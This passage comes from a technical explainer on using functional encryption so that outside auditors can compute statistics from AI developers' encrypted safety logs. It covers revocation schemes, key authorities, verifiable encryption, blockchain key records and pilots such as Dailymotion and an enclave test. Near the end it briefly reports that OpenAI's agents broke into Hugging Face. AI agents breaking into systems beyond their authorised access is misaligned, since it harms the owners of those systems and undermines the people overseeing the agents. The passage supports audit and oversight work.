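Revocation for weighted sums came five years later, when Luo, Al-Kuwari and colleagues (2022) presented the first efficient schemes that can both trace and revoke keys of this kind, in *Generic Construction of Trace-and-Revoke Inner Product Functional Encryption*. Anyone can run their tracing test, and their security proof covers attackers who wait before choosing which data to attack. The earlier *Traceable Inner Product Functional Encryption* offered tracing but no revocation, and had weaker guarantees about both who can run the test and which attackers the proof covers. *Privacy-Preserving Traceable Functional Encryption for Inner Product* (2024) also focuses on tracing, and lets only a designated tracer identify the holder of a key.

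The 2022 schemes tolerate colluding keys only up to a limit that the designers fix beforehand. A follow-up from the same group, *Fully Collusion Resistant Trace-and-Revoke Functional Encryption*, removes that limit and has a version based on LWE. Both use direct revocation, and Han and colleagues note as drawbacks that the schemes can remove a user but not a single function, and that a revoked user can still compute on data encrypted before the revocation.

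Another drawback of direct revocation is that the developer under audit controls the list of excluded auditors, because it does the encrypting. It could shut out a critical auditor by adding a name to the list. The auditor would notice when decryption failed, but would have no technical remedy.

A 2025 health-care scheme by Zhu and colleagues gives the job to a central authority instead. According to Han and colleagues, the authority updates the stored ciphertexts, so revoked users lose access to old data as well. But the authority also does all the encrypting, so an AI developer would have to give it readable logs, which would defeat much of the purpose of functional encryption. The scheme also relies on an assumption that quantum computers would break.

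In a scheme by Cini and colleagues, keys and ciphertexts carry tags, and a key works only on ciphertexts with the same tag. The holder of the master secret key can make a token that changes a ciphertext's tag, for example from "audit 2026" to "archive". Another party, such as a data broker, can apply the token without learning the contents. A key tagged "audit 2026" then no longer works on the converted ciphertext.

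A token works in only one direction, and each ciphertext's tag can change only once. Cini and colleagues chose these restrictions because a chain of updates could carry data to a tag that nobody intended. The authority can therefore lock a log only once, and after a second revocation the developer would have to encrypt the log again. Changing the tag also locks out everyone with the old tag, so the authority must issue new keys to the auditors who are staying. The security proof for the LWE version assumes a limit on how many tokens an attacker can obtain for each tag.

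Cini and colleagues contrast their approach with controlled functional encryption, in which an authority takes part in every decryption. Revocation is then simple, because the authority can refuse to help. But the authority must always be online and everyone must trust it, although a later version divides that trust among several authorities.

### The 2025 scheme for health records

The scheme by Han and colleagues, from September 2025, can withdraw single functions, uses indirect revocation and updates stored data. In an audit, the developer would take the place of the patients, and the auditors would take the place of the medical institutions. Three other parties run the system:

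- The central authority holds the master secret key and issues functional keys.
- The group manager gives each auditor a personal user key, keeps track of the system's version number and carries out revocations.
- The server stores the ciphertexts and updates them after a revocation.

The scheme assumes that the central authority and the group manager are trustworthy. It also assumes that the server follows instructions, though the server may try to learn about the data.

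Every ciphertext and every functional key belongs to a version, and decryption works only if the two versions match. The scheme enforces this by adding a part to the secrets that changes with each version. We can illustrate this with the toy numbers from the basic scheme, leaving out the noise and the matrices. Suppose the fixed part of the secrets is (3, 5) and the group manager's part for version 1 is (1, 2). The combined secrets are then (4, 7), and the functional key for the weights (2, 1) is 2 × 4 + 1 × 7 = 15.

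To revoke one auditor's right to use (2, 1), the parties take these steps:

1. The group manager picks a new part, (6, 0), and publishes a matching public value. The combined secrets are now (9, 5), so a working key for (2, 1) must be 2·9 + 5 = 23.
2. The central authority makes an update key for the server. This key contains the old secrets, encrypted under the new version.
3. The server uses the update key to replace the old mask on each stored ciphertext with a new one. It does the calculation on encrypted values and never sees the data.
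4. The group manager computes how much the functional key has to change. The difference between the two versions is (5, −2), and (5, −2)·(2, 1) = 8. It broadcasts the 8 in a form that the revoked auditor can't read.
5. The other auditors decrypt the 8 and add it to their old key, 15, to get 23. The revoked auditor is left with 15, which doesn't work in version 2.

The broadcast uses the same method as the 2017 system. The group manager hides the 8 with a random number k, then sends k the way the company sent the number 6 to B and C but not to A. Each auditor's user key is a functional key for a vector computed from the auditor's identity. These vectors have one more entry than the maximum number of auditors, so the group manager can exclude any number of auditors, even all of them.

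The master keys never change, and the developer needs only the current public values to encrypt a new log. But a revocation makes every functional key in the system out of date, including keys for functions that nobody has lost access to. The group manager therefore has to send a separate broadcast for each function. Each update also adds noise to the stored ciphertexts. The published condition for correct decryption covers only the noise in a fresh ciphertext, so it doesn't show how many revocations can occur before an old log stops decrypting correctly.

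Han and colleagues prove that breaking the scheme is at least as hard as breaking the 2016 LWE scheme by Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé. In their security game, the attacker must name the revoked function, the revoked users and the version in advance, then receives a log freshly encrypted under that version. The game therefore tests whether old keys fail on new data. The attacker never receives an old ciphertext that the server has updated, although protecting old data is one of the scheme's main attractions.

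### How fast it runs

Han and colleagues tested the scheme on an ordinary Dell laptop, with vectors of 5 or 10 entries and at most 5 or 10 institutions.

| Operation | Who does it | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting a vector | Developer | Less than 0.002 |
| Decrypting an answer | Auditor | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Making the update key | Central authority | 24 to 25 |
| Updating a ciphertext | Server | 0.8 to 0.9 |
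| Preparing the broadcast for one function | Group manager | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Updating a functional key | Auditor | 5.4 to 5.6 |

At these speeds, a server could update a year of weekly logs in less than a minute. If the developer also kept separate tables for 100,000 business customers, the update would take most of a day. An auditor with 20 functions would spend about two minutes updating keys after each revocation.

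These times would probably be much longer in a real system. The tests used n = 64, where n is the length of the secret list of numbers in the LWE problem. The paper gives no security level for that choice, and it is almost certainly too small to be safe. For comparison, the secret in the smallest version of ML-KEM, the NIST standard for lattice-based key exchange, has 512 numbers.

The paper's formula for key size gives about 137 gigabytes for a single update key with n = 512 and 32-bit numbers, even if the log consisted of just four weekly counts. The server needs only one such key per revocation, but running setup again would require none. Han and colleagues plan a more efficient version based on Ring-LWE, which would introduce the kind of algebraic structure that Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits.

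### What the collusion argument covers

Han and colleagues also argue that institutions can't combine their keys to get around the restrictions. Before issuing a functional key, the central authority subtracts a number that depends on both the function and the holder. Suppose the plain key is 15, institution A's number is 6 and institution B's is 2. A then receives 9 and B receives 13. A's user key reveals the 6, so A can add it back and get 15. If A gets hold of B's functional key, it can't turn the 13 into a working key, because A's user key doesn't reveal the 2.

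This prevents anyone from using a functional key with another person's user key. But A has to compute the plain key, 15, to decrypt anything, and anyone can use that plain key because A's number has cancelled out of it. After the revocation, an auditor who still has access could send the revoked auditor the new plain key, 23, or just the change, 8. Either one would restore the revoked auditor's access to that function until the next version.

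Neither the collusion argument nor the formal proof covers this case, and the scheme has no tracing procedure to find out who shared the key. The rules of the security game forbid giving the attacker a current functional key for the revoked function. As printed, however, they let the attacker request any user key, including an unrevoked auditor's. With that key and the revoked auditor's old functional key, the attacker could read the broadcast and win immediately, so the proof makes sense only if the attacker has no such user key.

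A helpful auditor could also send the revoked auditor the answers, which no encryption scheme can prevent. But a plain key is more useful than an answer, because the revoked auditor can use it on every log in that version without further help. The revoked auditor can also add it to other plain keys to make keys for new functions, as in the basic scheme.

### Keys that need a server's help

*Efficient Quantum-resistant Delegable Data Analysis Scheme with Revocation and Keyword Search* (Han, Han and Zhou, December 2025) describes a different scheme, designed for mobile cloud computing, in which phones leave the heavy calculations to a server. The server does the first half of each decryption, and the user finishes it with a functional key that works only for one time period.

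For each period, the central authority sends the server an update key for every function it permits. To withdraw a function from one user, the authority adds the user to that function's revocation list, and the next update key won't work for that user. The authority keeps update keys short by arranging users as the leaves of a binary tree. An update key then needs only one part for each of the largest branches that contain no revoked users. With eight users, if user 3 is revoked, the update key has three parts: one for user 4, one for users 1 and 2, and one for users 5 to 8.

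Users contact the central authority only once and then make their own functional keys, for any weights they like. The server's half therefore determines what they can compute, and anyone not on a function's revocation list can use that function. If auditors had different scopes, the authority would have to list every excluded auditor each time it introduced a function. The developer would also have to encrypt every log separately for each auditor, because the ciphertext depends on the user's identity.

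Han, Han and Zhou tested this scheme with n = 64 as well, for 8 or 16 users. The user's half of decryption took about 0.01 seconds, compared with more than 2 seconds for decryption in the September scheme, but the published timings leave out the server's half. Encrypting a vector of 5 or 10 entries took about three minutes, compared with about 0.002 seconds in the September scheme. They attribute the slower encryption to the keyword search, which the September scheme doesn't offer.

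### Old copies, old answers and sums

Suppose an auditor downloads a log in March and keeps it with the functional key. When the group manager revokes the key in June, the September scheme updates the server's copy of the log but can't change the auditor's copy. The saved ciphertext and the old key still belong to the same version, so the auditor can still compute the March figure.

Han and colleagues say that a revoked institution cannot compute on data encrypted before the revocation. That can be true only if the institution has no old copy of the ciphertext and must fetch it from the server, and if the server has deleted every earlier version, including those in its backups. But institutions in their system download ciphertexts to decrypt them, so a revoked institution may still have old copies.

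If the auditor already computed the figure in March, the saved copy reveals nothing new to them. Saved copies matter more if the auditor downloaded many logs without opening them, or if a thief breaks into the auditor's computers after the contract ends.

The December scheme handles old copies better. The auditor normally receives only a partly decrypted result for one function, and even the full ciphertext is useless without the server's half. But if the server has kept its update keys for March, it can still help a revoked auditor with March's logs. Old data is therefore protected only if the server deletes its old update keys or refuses to use them.

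No scheme can take back an answer the auditor already has. That answer can become more revealing after the auditor loses the key, because the developer may later publish a figure that the former auditor can subtract from it. A developer worried about what an answer might reveal therefore has to object before the authority issues the key.

In the third case, the auditor can compute the revoked function using its remaining keys. Suppose the auditor has keys for the number of blocked sessions, (0, 0, 1, 0), the number of escalated sessions, (0, 0, 0, 1), and their sum, (0, 0, 1, 1). If the group manager revokes only the key for (0, 0, 1, 1), the auditor can still get the sum for every new log by using the other two keys and adding the results.

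The September scheme still counts as secure in this case because its security game never tests whether the sum stays hidden. As in the game for the basic schemes, the attacker chooses two logs, and every function for which the attacker has had a key must give the same answer on both. Only the revoked function is exempt. But if the logs agree on blocked sessions and on escalated sessions, they must also agree on the sum. For example, if the attacker chooses (9400, 310, 42, 8) and (9300, 410, 42, 8), the revoked function gives 50 for both. The game for the December scheme has the same gap.

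The September game also counts keys from earlier versions. It therefore gives no guarantee for these three functions, even if the group manager revokes all three at once, because any two of the answers determine the third. This seems to be a weakness of the definition more than of the scheme, since the auditor still could not update any of the three keys.

Before withdrawing a function, the authority therefore needs to check whether the auditor's remaining keys can reproduce it. If they can, it has to withdraw at least one of those keys too. In this example, it would have to withdraw the key for either the count of blocked sessions or the count of escalated ones. The check is simple linear algebra, but the authority needs a complete record of the auditor's keys and of any related figures the auditor can get elsewhere.

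## Who holds the master key, and how an auditor knows the encrypted data are real

Restrictions on an auditor's keys work only if the key authority enforces them honestly. The authority itself can bypass them all, because its master secret key can decrypt every log encrypted under the matching public key, including old ones. Cryptographers call this problem key escrow. Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues (2026) describe the holder of the master secret key as "a central point of trust and a particularly sensitive target for compromise".

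### If the developer holds the master key

A developer that holds the master secret key sees the weights in every key request and can refuse the key or delay it until after a product launch.

The developer could also issue a false key. It picks the random number r when it encrypts, so it can work out how far a false key will shift the answer. In the toy run, r was 3, the key for the weights (2, 1) was 15 and the answer was 11. If the developer hands over 17 instead of 15, the auditor subtracts too large a mask and gets 11 − 3·2 = 5.

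In the DDH scheme, the auditor can catch the false key by checking it against the public values, 16 and 34. Combining these with the weights gives 16²·34, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 47. The true key gives 2^15, which also leaves 9, but the false one gives 2^17, which leaves 36. Other schemes may need more elaborate checks. *Verifiable Functional Encryption* (Badrinarayanan, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) pointed out that almost all earlier research had ignored dishonest authorities and dishonest encryptors. Ignoring them makes sense in ordinary encryption, because people who choose their own keys have little to gain by sabotaging those keys.

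### If a regulator holds it

If a regulator is the key authority, the developer can't block a key, and it doesn't see the weights unless the regulator shares them. The regulator would also find it harder to rig an answer, because it doesn't know r and a false key would produce nonsense instead of a figure of its choice. The regulator could still refuse keys to auditors it disliked, such as a critical research group.

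The greater danger is that the regulator can read any log it obtains. The developer could send its ciphertexts only to the auditor, so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has both the ciphertexts and the master secret key. This protection fails if someone at the regulator cooperates with someone at the auditor, or if a thief breaks into both. A regulator that oversees five developers would also keep five master secret keys, perhaps on the same system.

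### If several parties hold it jointly

Two bodies can split the master secret key so that neither can use it alone. Suppose a regulator picks (1, 5) at random and an independent trustee picks (3, 2). These add up to (4, 7), the master secret key from the toy run, but nobody needs to write down the sum. For the weights (2, 1), the regulator computes 2·1 + 5 = 7 and the trustee computes 2·3 + 2 = 8. The auditor adds these to get 15, the same key that the unsplit master key would give. Both bodies see the weights, and either can block a key. If they work together, they can still read all the encrypted data.

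When several developers contribute data to a joint total, they don't need an outside authority. In *Decentralized Multi-Client Functional Encryption for Inner Product*, each data owner keeps its own secret number, and the owners produce functional keys together. Suppose developer A's secret is 4 and developer B's is 7. For the weights (2, 1), A must contribute 8 and B 7. Anyone who saw the 8 could halve it to find A's secret, so A adds a mask of 20 and sends 28, while B adds 30 and sends 37. The auditor adds these to get 65 and has a value that removes only the combined mask of 50, leaving 15. In the real scheme, the 15 stays hidden in an exponent, and the auditor needs pairings to use it.

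The developers have to interact once, during setup, and afterwards each can produce its share of a key alone. No key works unless every developer contributes, so any of them can veto a question. Before they agree to a new key, they also need to consider what it would reveal about old data, since a key issued in 2027 would reveal the joint totals for 2026.

Later work made this approach more flexible. *Decentralizing Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (Abdalla, Benhamouda and colleagues, 2019) gives a general method for converting suitable multi-client schemes into decentralised ones. In dynamic decentralised schemes, companies can join at different times and make their own keys. Each company names the set of companies with which its data may be combined, and decryption yields a total only if they all name the same set. *Attribute-Based Multi-Input FE (and more) for Attribute-Weighted Sums*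 (Agrawal, Tomida and Yadav) extends this to tables with public attributes and private values.

These schemes protect developers from each other and from a central authority, but they don't help an auditor who wants a figure the developers would prefer to withhold. If the system has only one developer, decentralisation changes nothing, because that developer still controls every key.

### Registered functional encryption

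Registered functional encryption removes the master secret key. Each auditor makes their own secret key and registers the matching public key and a permitted function with a party called the curator. In *Registered (Inner-Product) Functional Encryption* (2023), the curator has no secrets. Its only tasks are to update the system's public key whenever someone registers and to give existing users helper keys so that they can still decrypt. The curator makes no random choices, so anyone can check its calculations by repeating them. *Registered Functional Encryptions from Pairings* (2024) presents the first such scheme for weighted sums, and another for quadratic functions.

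In an audit, the developer could read the register before encrypting a log. The developer might see that one auditor may compute (0, 0, 1, 1) and that nobody has registered a function that reveals the whole table. Removing an auditor from the register should also block their access to later logs, because the curator computes the public key from the list of registered users. The removal would not affect logs the developer had already encrypted.

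Even without a master secret key, somebody has to decide which functions auditors may register, so the argument over scope remains. Someone must also generate the system's starting values and then delete the secret numbers used to produce them. If the developer dislikes an entry in the register, it can refuse to encrypt, although everyone would notice.

*When KGC Meets Curator* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines registration with ordinary key authorities. Authorities register at the upper level, where nobody holds a master secret key, and each then issues keys within its own subsystem. Several national regulators could register, and each could read only what developers encrypted for its own subsystem. The concrete schemes limit how many authorities can register, and they use pairings, so a quantum computer could break them.

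### A correct answer about a false log

The developer encrypts the data no matter who controls the keys. Suppose the true weekly log is (9400, 310, 42, 8), so the safety filter blocked or escalated 50 sessions. If the developer deletes 40 of them and encrypts (9400, 310, 8, 2), the auditor's key for (0, 0, 1, 1) gives 10 instead of 50, even though the key is genuine, the calculation is correct and nobody has broken the encryption.

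An auditor who knew from another source that the service had 9,760 sessions that week might notice that this log contains only 9,720. But the developer could relabel the 40 sessions as ordinary instead of deleting them. The log would then be (9440, 310, 8, 2), which has the right total and still gives 10.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues use the example of a bank that gives an auditor limited access to its encrypted transactions. They observe that an audit is meant to provide assurance when nobody trusts the audited organisation, but the standard definitions of functional encryption provide none if that organisation cheats. Researchers have since published several kinds of verification, but none of them shows that a log's contents are true.

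### Making all the answers fit one log

Badrinarayanan and colleagues add two public tests, one for ciphertexts and one for functional keys, and call the result verifiable functional encryption. If a ciphertext passes its test, it contains exactly one set of data, and every functional key that passes its own test gives the right answer for those data. This holds even if the developer ran setup dishonestly.

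The guarantee stops a developer from building a ciphertext that gives different auditors contradictory answers. For example, the developer couldn't report 42 blocked sessions to one auditor, 8 escalated sessions to another and a combined total of 10 to a third. The developer might still try to make 42 and 10 consistent by encrypting −32 escalated sessions. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that one can extend their schemes with a public rule that the encrypted data must obey, which could forbid negative counts.

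Zero-knowledge proofs that the developer followed each step would make verification easier, but the usual ones need trustworthy starting values, which a dishonest developer could have rigged during setup. Badrinarayanan and colleagues therefore use a weaker kind of proof that needs no starting values. This proof hides the data only if the statement being proved could be true in more than one way, so they run several copies of the encryption scheme side by side, and the developer proves that enough of them are sound without revealing which.

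It's surprisingly hard to make the copies agree. Suppose there are three copies, and the developer has to prove only that two of them give the reported answer. It could then encrypt these numbers:

| Question | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Answer that two copies support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sessions | 42 | 42 | 35 | 42 |
| Escalated sessions | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Both together | 50 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

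Two copies support each answer, but the answers contradict each other because 42 + 8 is not 43. If the developer proved that two copies contain the same log, this contradiction could not occur, but Badrinarayanan and colleagues could then no longer prove that the data stay hidden. Their solution starts with five copies and adds a mechanism they call locked trapdoors.

They also show that verifiable functional encryption cannot satisfy the simulation-based definition of security, even with a single key and a single ciphertext, so developers and auditors would have to accept the indistinguishability definition. Soroush, Iovino and colleagues observe in *Verifiable Inner Product Encryption Scheme* that the general method lacks efficient constructions. Their own scheme is for inner-product encryption, which usually tests only whether an inner product is zero.

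The false log (9440, 310, 8, 2) passes every test because it is internally consistent. A developer could also send each auditor a different valid ciphertext, so auditors would need to check that they all have the same one. Requiring consistency still makes lying riskier, because the developer has to settle on one false log before it knows what auditors will ask later, and any outside figure that contradicts the log could expose the lie.

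### Letting outsiders check an answer

Verifiable functional encryption gives assurance to whoever holds the functional key, but the people who read an audit report usually don't hold one. *Publicly Auditable Functional Encryption* (Koutsos and Papadopoulos, 2023) presents schemes that let an outsider check an answer without the key. The paper calls this outsider the auditor, but in an AI audit the outsider might be a regulator that receives figures from an audit firm.

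The key authority publishes a commitment to the firm's functional key. Nobody can read the key from the commitment, and only one key fits it. When the firm reports 50, it also proves that the committed key gives 50 on that ciphertext. The firm doesn't give the regulator the key itself, because the regulator could then compute the same statistic for every log it obtained.

What the proof is worth depends on who might be cheating:

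| Who may cheat | What a verified 50 proves | Copies of the encryption scheme | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit firm | The developer's encrypted data give 50 | 1 | Adaptive |
| Audit firm and developer | Some data exist that give 50 | 1 | Adaptive |
| Audit firm and key authority | The developer's encrypted data give 50 | 4 | Adaptive |
| All three | Some data exist that give 50 | 4 | Selective |

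An AI audit has to allow for a dishonest developer. Against one, the guarantee is weak for a simple count, because almost any whole number could be the total of some log. The method is more useful against a firm that misreports what it decrypted. For that case, Koutsos and Papadopoulos also describe a lightweight scheme for weighted sums of data from several sources.

They considered having the party that encrypts the data prove facts directly to the outsider, but thought that party might be offline or unwilling. This is less of a problem in AI audits, since the developer is a company that a regulator can order to respond.

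Nuoskala, Rabbaninejad and colleagues, in *FE[r]Chain*, apply a similar check to the sale of statistics. In their 2024 scheme, users encrypt data, such as readings from smart electricity meters, and a curator sells an analyst a weighted average of the data. The analyst might refuse to pay after receiving the answer, or the curator might take the money and not deliver. So the curator first proves that the locked answer is correct, and a blockchain payment goes through only if the curator reveals the secret that unlocks the answer.

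The proof shows the analyst that the curator computed the right sum from the ciphertexts, but not that the ciphertexts contain true data, because the scheme assumes that users are honest. That assumption may be reasonable for households with electricity meters, but a developer under audit has an obvious motive to cheat. The scheme also assumes that the curator, who can read all the data, doesn't collude with the analyst.

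Nuoskala and colleagues consider the general construction by Badrinarayanan and colleagues mainly theoretical, but say more recent work has made verification practical for weighted sums. They chose a scheme related to DDH because the structure of LWE ciphertexts makes efficient verification difficult, and none of the LWE schemes they reviewed supported it. A developer that wants protection against quantum computers may therefore have to give up some ability to prove its answers.

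### A public record of keys

Xu, Li and Joshi (2021), in *T3AB*, put the record of key requests and responses on the public Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can inspect it and nobody can quietly edit it. Issuing a key takes four steps:

1. The auditor posts a signed request that includes the weights.
2. A program on the blockchain checks whether the weights could reveal too much about individual records.
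3. If the request passes, the authority sends the auditor the functional key and posts the key's hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover the key. If it refuses, it has to post the refusal.
4. The auditor posts a receipt.

The record makes it hard for an authority to secretly ignore a request or falsely claim that it sent a key. Both sides also pay deposits, and anyone who detects misconduct can claim a reward from the offender's deposit. An outsider who saw the weights (1, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹²) on the blockchain could warn the developer that a single key for those weights would reveal the whole weekly log.

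But an authority could derive a key privately and give it to a friendly auditor, leaving no trace on the blockchain. Xu and colleagues exclude such collusion from their security analysis and suggest that financial incentives could discourage it. T3AB also records nothing about whether the encrypted data are true.

The program was tested on Rinkeby, an Ethereum test network, using a MacBook Pro and five accounts for the different roles. The keys and other cryptographic values were simulated or prepared in advance. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas.

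| Step | Time in milliseconds | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Posting a request | 96 | 43,173 |
| Posting the authority's response | 55 | 84,211 |
| Posting a receipt | 49 | 43,402 |
| Inspecting a completed request | 41 | 24,511 |

The gas figures are uncertain, because the paper's text gives values about ten times higher for the same steps. The times cover only the program's execution. Xu and colleagues estimate that confirming a transaction takes about six minutes, but that delay would hardly matter in an audit that lasts months. The tests measured speed and cost, not whether outsiders would catch a dishonest authority.

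The security argument also assumes that nobody can forge Ethereum's signatures, which use a 256-bit elliptic curve. Someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge these signatures, and therefore the requests and receipts.

### Whether the auditor's question stays secret

T3AB makes every auditor's weights public, and even without a blockchain the key authority sees them. This could give the developer another way to improve its figures. If the developer knows that the auditor counts blocked and escalated sessions, it can start only flagging borderline sessions instead of blocking or escalating them. The count might then fall from 50 to 10 without the developer deleting or falsifying any records.

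*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that researchers have concentrated on protecting developers' secrets and neglected those of auditors. Let P_D be the set of information that the developer wants to keep private, and R_A the set that the auditor requires from the developer. Similarly, let P_A be the set that the auditor wants to keep private, and R_D the set that the developer requires from the auditor. A mutual privacy problem exists if P_D overlaps with R_A and P_A overlaps with R_D.

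For deployment logs, P_D and R_A might both contain users' conversations. P_A could contain the auditor's weights, and R_D could contain proof that the auditor is staying within scope. Functional encryption reduces the first overlap because the auditor now requires a statistic instead of the conversations. The second overlap remains because the simplest way to prove that a question is within scope is to reveal it.

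Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognised an official test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emission controls underperformed outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues think Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about the test. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system.

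Evaluators today mostly query a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the ARC-AGI benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully private set. Evaluators have little leverage to demand better terms because most evaluations are voluntary for the developer.

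Functional encryption would be an improvement in one respect. The auditor decrypts on their own computer, so the developer doesn't see the answer or learn how often the auditor uses the key. Only the request for the key reveals the question.

Bucknall and colleagues take two objections to secret evaluations seriously. The first is that outsiders can't judge the quality of an evaluation they know nothing about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that the degree of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the subject is. The second objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluate them. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators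 more access and information instead, and that greater independence may be worth some duplicated work.

Secrecy seems less important for routine statistics than for test questions. Regulators who want to compare how often different companies' filters intervene have to publish what counts as an intervention, and a developer can guess most of the useful questions about a log with only four columns. Secrecy matters more when an auditor picks out particular sessions from a large table, perhaps ones the auditor created to test whether the developer would log them properly.

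### Function-hiding and blind keys

Function-hiding schemes conceal the weights as well as the data. In *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption*, an attacker with a ciphertext and a key can't tell which data and weights were used if others would give the same answer. For example, the data (3, 5) with the weights (2, 1) looks the same as the data (3, 4) with the weights (1, 2), since both give 11.

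This hides the question from the wrong party for an audit. It conceals the weights from whoever holds the functional key, but the authority that makes the key still knows them. Nguyen and colleagues' example is a consulting firm that wants to hide its formula from clients so that they keep paying for updates, whereas in an audit the auditor holds the key and has no reason to hide the weights from themselves.

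Function hiding also requires a secret encryption key, as Alborch Escobar (2024) noted in a conference talk. If anyone could encrypt, the holder of a hidden key could encrypt (1, 0, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and each answer would reveal one weight. In the basic function-hiding schemes, a developer therefore needs the master secret key to encrypt its own logs, which makes it the key authority again. According to Nguyen and colleagues, all known function-hiding schemes rely on pairings, and there is little hope of building them with the usual lattice methods.

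In *Blind Functional Encryption*, the auditor and the key authority run a protocol that gives the auditor a functional key without revealing the function to the authority, which is the party that should not learn it. The 2026 work by Nuoskala and colleagues, which has a related aim, uses homomorphic encryption to derive functional keys under encryption and divides the task among three parties.

But blind keys put the developer's data at risk, because an authority that can't see the weights can't distinguish a request for (0, 0, 1, 1) from one for (1, 10⁴, 10⁸, 10¹²), which would reveal the whole log. It also can't check whether a new key, combined with the auditor's earlier ones, would reveal the number of escalated sessions. The auditor would have to prove that the hidden weights satisfy an agreed rule that takes account of all the auditor's earlier keys.

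Bucknall and colleagues suggest a less technical solution, in which a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. A regulator that held the master secret key could be this intermediary. It would compare each request with the agreed scope and the auditor's earlier keys, and tell the developer only whether the request was acceptable. Bucknall and colleagues warn that developers may resist giving up control and that the intermediary must be trustworthy and unbiased.

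## How other audit methods compare

An auditor who wants to know how many sessions a safety filter blocked or escalated last week can ask the developer, who counts them in its own records and reports a number, such as 50. This requires no master secret key, and the developer closes the auditor's account when the audit ends. Functional encryption is worth its drawbacks only if it offers something that this arrangement lacks.

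### When the developer runs the query

A developer that works on readable records can compute any function. It can confirm that the filter blocked or escalated fewer than 1% of sessions, whereas a linear key would reveal the exact figure. It can also find the longest session, search training data for near-duplicates or have a language model read every conversation. It can add fresh noise to each answer without hiding it in a key. No encrypted log leaves the company, so attackers can't collect ciphertexts now and decrypt them in twenty years.

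If the developer computes the answer to the auditor's question, the auditor has to trust it, because the developer can report a false number. With functional encryption, the auditor computes the answer from a ciphertext they already have, so a dishonest developer must falsify the log before it knows what the auditor will ask.

Functional encryption also lets the auditor work offline, so the developer can't delay an answer once the auditor has the key and the ciphertexts. Anyone can store the ciphertexts, because no one can read them without a key.

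Safe storage adds little if the developer keeps its own logs, since the developer can read them anyway. Safe storage would be useful if a law required developers to deposit each month's log with an outside archive, so that they couldn't rewrite it after an accident. An auditor with a key could then examine an old log even if the developer refused to cooperate or had gone out of business.

Working offline helps an auditor most when the developer has reason to obstruct, but it doesn't give the auditor a right to ask more questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face was by three researchers who spent six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report.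 A company that allows only seven questions would presumably issue only the keys needed to answer them. The break-in also didn't trigger California's reporting rules, which cover a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". The investigators mainly lacked legal powers, which encryption can't provide.

### The Dailymotion pilot

OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes PySyft, software that organises remote queries. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes two trials of PySyft. The first took place in 2023 with the French video platform Dailymotion. The trial was part of the work of the Christchurch Call, a coalition of more than 120 governments, online services and civil-society groups that formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in Christchurch, New Zealand.

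Outside researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm amplified suggestive videos. The trial went as follows:

1. Dailymotion uploaded a table to a secure server. The table linked each video's title, tags and other details to how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data so that they could write their code.
3. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation of what it would do.
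4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real table.

The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real table, they and the company could skip an extensive legal review.

The researchers could have used an inner-product key to answer the question only if Dailymotion had anticipated the calculation when it encrypted the data. Correlating suggestiveness with recommendation, for example, requires multiplying the two numbers for each video, so Dailymotion would have had to encrypt those products in advance. With PySyft, the researchers could choose the calculation after the data were in place.

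The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can study a live commercial algorithm without seeing its data. It is much weaker evidence about audits that a company doesn't want, because Dailymotion volunteered, and in all of OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owner could refuse any question. The paper therefore suggests that legislation should back important research projects. It points to a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

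### Secure enclaves

In the Dailymotion pilot, the company controlled the data and approved the code. A secure enclave, a part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read, can use remote attestation to prove to both sides which code ran. When a program starts inside the enclave, the chip hashes the program and its settings, then signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program both sides approved.

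For a deployment log, the two sides could approve a program that counts blocked and escalated sessions and releases only the total, or only a "yes" or "no". The auditor would not need a functional key, and revoking access would mean refusing to run any more programs for that auditor.

OpenMined's second trial used an enclave to test a model instead of a log. Anthropic supplied the model, and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied a set of biology questions and the code to run them. The enclave was meant to hide the questions from Anthropic and the model from the institute, and each side could veto any computation. Once the model and the questions were in place, the test took less than two hours.

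Both secrets were stand-ins. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. The trial therefore tested the procedure, but not whether the protection would hold against someone with a real motive to break it. *Enabling External Scrutiny* says that the largest models will need significant engineering work but that the basic research problems are solved.

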